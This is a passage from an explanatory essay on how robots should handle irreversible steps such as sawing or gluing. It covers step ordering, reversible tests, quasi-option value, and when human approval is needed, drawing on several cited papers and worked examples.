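4. Reinforcement learning trains a controller to meet the remaining condition. The controller earns reward for bringing the cube closer and loses reward for breaking a condition that the planner has already met.

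The controller gets no extra reward for keeping the other conditions intact. When Yildirim and colleagues added one, the controller learned to stay still, and success fell from nine runs in ten to one in ten.

The method restores only what its conditions describe, here distances and the gripper's width, so it would not detect a dent in the cube. If the planner's part goes badly wrong, the program runs it again with a new random seed, whereas a physical robot would have to continue from wherever the first attempt left the cube.

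For a sawn board, the target would include "the board is in one piece". No available action achieves that, so the planner would pass the condition on to the learning program, which would practise without succeeding. The method can't distinguish a reversal that is hard to learn from an impossible one.

A repair can also make things worse. *FORGE* (2026), which covers programs for reworking faulty assemblies, lists two such failures: taking apart more than the repair requires and "repairing" an assembly that has no fault.

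### Measure, clamp, cut

Suppose a robot has to cut a 600 mm shelf from a longer board. It has laid the board under the saw and has three steps left: clamp the board, measure the length beyond the blade, and cut. It can release the clamp, and measuring changes nothing, so the commit point comes just before the cut.

Say the robot lays the board in the wrong place 10% of the time, and clamping shifts the board 5% of the time. The measurement is always right, the two errors never cancel out, and the robot corrects any error it finds before cutting.

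| Order | Steps before the commit point | Spoiled boards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| clamp, cut, measure | 1 | 14.5% |
| measure, clamp, cut | 2 | 5% |
| clamp, measure, cut | 2 | 0% |

Moving the cut to the end delays the commit point by one step, which gives the robot time to find the first kind of error. The last two orders have the same commit point, but the last one is better because the robot measures after clamping, when nothing else can shift the board. The robot therefore has to cut last and make its final check directly before cutting.

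*NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes a robot that had to cut a marked circle out of drywall in a disaster-response contest. Its software automatically corrected its angle to the wall, but the robot was still misaligned, and its pre-programmed cutting motion left some of the marked material in place. An operator noticed during the cut, took control of the arm and moved it upwards, which broke the drywall and completed the task.

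This remedy worked because the robot had removed too little material. A carpenter can likewise cut a shelf too long at first, because a board that is too short can't be lengthened. The robot could cut the board at 603 mm, try it in the gap and then trim it. That takes an extra cut, but the robot doesn't commit to the final length until the second one. Similarly, a robot can pour slightly less than it needs, weigh the bowl and top it up. When handing over a cup, it can keep its grip until it feels the person take the weight.

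If a task has several irreversible steps, the robot can't leave them all until last, so it needs another way to order them. Suppose it has to cut a board worth 5 and glue a fitting worth 50 to it. The cut fails 20% of the time and the gluing 5%, and a failure ruins everything joined so far. If the robot cuts first, it loses 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 55 = 3.2 on average. If it glues first, it loses 0.05 × 55 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 55 = 13.2. The step that is likely to fail should therefore come before the one that adds expensive parts.

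### Tests the robot can take back

A planner can determine where tests belong in a plan. In *I Won't Know Until I Try*, Yuan and Holladay (2026) gave a robot tasks in which it didn't know at first whether an object would move, a pen had ink, a drawer would open or a container was empty. For each property, the planner records whether the robot has tested it and whether the result was positive. An action that depends on the property has a positive result as a precondition, so the planner has to put the test first. It assumes the result will be positive and revises the plan if it isn't.

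The sawing robot could use the same technique. If cutting requires "length checked" and clamping deletes that fact, the planner can find only the safe order, in which the robot checks the length after clamping and before cutting.

In simulation, Yuan and Holladay's robot, which kept the parts of its plan that still worked after a surprise, completed 152 of 160 trials. A version that planned from scratch after every surprise completed 145. In the harder tasks, keeping the working parts of the plan also reduced the average total time by between a quarter and two-thirds. Both versions ran the tests, so this comparison doesn't measure how much the tests themselves helped.

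The tests can have side effects. A push moves the object by an amount the robot can't predict, and in one example, a mug that failed the test then blocked three movements the robot had already planned. The real arm pressed with up to 10 newtons before it classed an object as immovable, a force that a mug can withstand but a wine glass might not. The planner also assumes every test result is correct.

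Parts that snap together can break if a robot keeps pushing when they are misaligned. In *Error Identification and Recovery in Robotic Snap Assembly* (2021), a robot stopped, identified the misalignment and corrected it. For one of two kinds of error, it made an extra probing movement to identify the problem. It recovered in all three attempts at each kind without breaking the part. Six recoveries are too few to establish a failure rate, but the approach is sensible.

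When no harmless test exists, the robot can rehearse on something expendable. In *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Oh, Borgioli and colleagues, 2025), a robot cut gallbladders away from pig livers outside the body. A rehearsal uses up time and material, and it is informative only if the practice object resembles the real one. A liver on a bench, for example, doesn't bleed or move with the patient's breathing.

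### What waiting is worth

Economists have studied the same problem in decisions such as whether to clear a forest. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can lower the net benefit of an activity and justify restricting it. But they also wrote that the irreversibility of an action "does not mean that it should not be undertaken" (quoted in Fisher and Hanemann, 1985, *Quasi-Option Value*). Irreversibility reduces the benefits, which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs as usual.

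Quasi-option value is the gain from putting off an irreversible choice until more information is available. Suppose an irreversible step earns a reward of 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 20 otherwise. Acting now yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If a perfect test subtracts 1 from the reward, the robot can test first and act only when the step will succeed, which yields 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 on average. Testing first is better than acting now as long as the test subtracts less than 6.

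*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) gives a general rule that acting now is best only if its advantage over never acting exceeds the value of learning first plus the value of still being able to act later without learning. In the example, acting now has an advantage of 1. Learning adds 5 after subtracting the penalty for testing, and the chance to act later is worth 1 if delay does not reduce the payoff. Since 1 is less than 6, the robot should wait.

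Waiting is also better than banning the step. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, shows that waiting beats a permanent commitment to preserve a forest if the decision-maker might learn something that justifies clearing it. In the example, a robot that is forbidden to take the step gains 0, while one that must test first gains 6.

Whether the test is worth its price depends on how likely the step is to succeed:

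| Probability of success | Act at once | Test first | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | −18.5 | −0.5 | never act |
| 0.50 | −5 | 4 | test |
| 0.70 | 1 | 6 | test |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 8.5 | either |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 8.9 | act at once |

With a penalty of 1 for testing, the test is worthwhile for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.95. Outside that range, the result would change the robot's decision too rarely to justify the penalty.

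A less reliable test is worth less. Suppose the probability of success is still 0.7 and the test is right 80% of the time, whether or not the step would succeed. Testing first is then worth 0.56 × 10 − 0.06 × 20 − 1 = 3.4. If the test is right only 60% of the time, the value falls to 0.8, and acting at once is better. A rehearsal on a poor substitute could easily be that unreliable.

Waiting can also remove options. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay can gradually reduce the benefits of acting or mean missing the right moment. Suppose the robot has already spread glue on a joint, and there is a 75% chance that the glue will set before a perfect test is finished. Testing first is then worth only 0.25 × 7 − 1 = 0.75, so the robot should press the parts together now.

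Doing nothing may also cause irreversible damage. The OECD chapter's example is global warming, which continues while governments wait for better science. Similarly, a robot that could stop a flood by cutting through a pipe may allow permanent damage if it waits.

Sometimes the only way to learn is to act. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of offshore oil, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. They accept that this strengthens the case for some development, but by how much depends on how large a first step is needed to get the information. The robot in *RoboNinja* (2023) cuts soft material away from a hard core it can't see. When the knife hits the core, the robot updates its estimate of the core's position and adjusts the cut, which works because each stroke commits it to very little. With the final system's settings, it could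 remove over 90% of the soft material.

### Whether a person has to approve

A designer can write a rule that permits an irreversible step in advance. Gavšin argues that a person who uses a floor-cleaning robot has made an informed decision to let it remove the dirt. Someone who buys a sawing robot has similarly agreed to sawn boards. But the rule would also let the robot saw a board that somebody was saving for a table.

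One reason to require approval each time is that people make mistakes and change their minds. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a theoretical robot that aims to preserve people's ability to achieve their own goals. The robot sometimes asks for confirmation because a command might be a mistake, and because carrying out an irreversible command leaves the person unable to reverse the choice.

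There is also little reason to trust current robots to stay still when they should. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested six versions of models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. All six produced movements by default when given no task. Extra training on examples of inaction taught them only to recognise the surface form of such inputs. A robot controlled by such a model shouldn't hold a saw unless something outside the model can stop the robot from starting.

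Surgery, where almost every step is a cut, still relies on human control. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that surgeons remain in charge in hospitals, although a robot has completed a complex procedure on experimental tissue. *ArthroCut* (2026), a paper on robotic bone cutting, notes that leading surveys call for meaningful human oversight as autonomy increases.

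The objections to having a person approve every irreversible step are mostly practical. There may be nobody to ask when a pipe bursts at night. A person who has to approve fifty cuts a day may stop looking at them, and may not be able to see a 3 mm error anyway. Approval also covers only the start of a continuous movement, because nobody can approve each millimetre of a cut.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) proposes a compromise in which the robot carries out an instruction, asks about it or refuses it, whichever has the lowest expected cost. The standard settings assign a cost of 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction, 5 to carrying out an ambiguous one, 4 to refusing a clear one and 1 to asking about a clear one. When the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot acts without asking if it is more than about 95% sure that the instruction is clear.

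On household instructions, this method had an average cost of 0.28, compared with 0.57–0.83 for three simpler methods, and it carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. In two new settings, a production cell and a delivery robot, its cost was significantly lower in only half of the comparisons. All the tests used written instructions and no physical robot, so they measured how well the method judges requests but did not measure how safely a robot cuts.

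CATWAY has no separate category for irreversible steps, so it treats a clear instruction to saw a board the same as a clear instruction to fetch one. A designer could change this by raising the penalty for misunderstandings when a step cannot be undone. If the penalty for carrying out an ambiguous instruction is 20 instead of 5, the certainty needed to act without asking rises from 83% to 95%.

This seems better than requiring approval for every irreversible step. A surgeon should stay in control because a mistake could kill the patient and the surgeon is there anyway. For a cheap board, a designer's rule and a measurement after clamping are probably enough.

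Approval doesn't make a step safe, however. Derner assigns a penalty of 2 for asking about an unsafe instruction because the robot may still carry it out if the person insists. The person also needs to know what they are approving, so the best time to ask is usually at the commit point, when the robot can report that the board is in the clamp and measures 600 mm. The robots trained with PAINT called for help once they were stuck, which would be too late for a step that can't be undone. The robot should ask about a glued joint before it opens the tube, because wet glue can't be left until morning if nobody answers, as a clamped board can.
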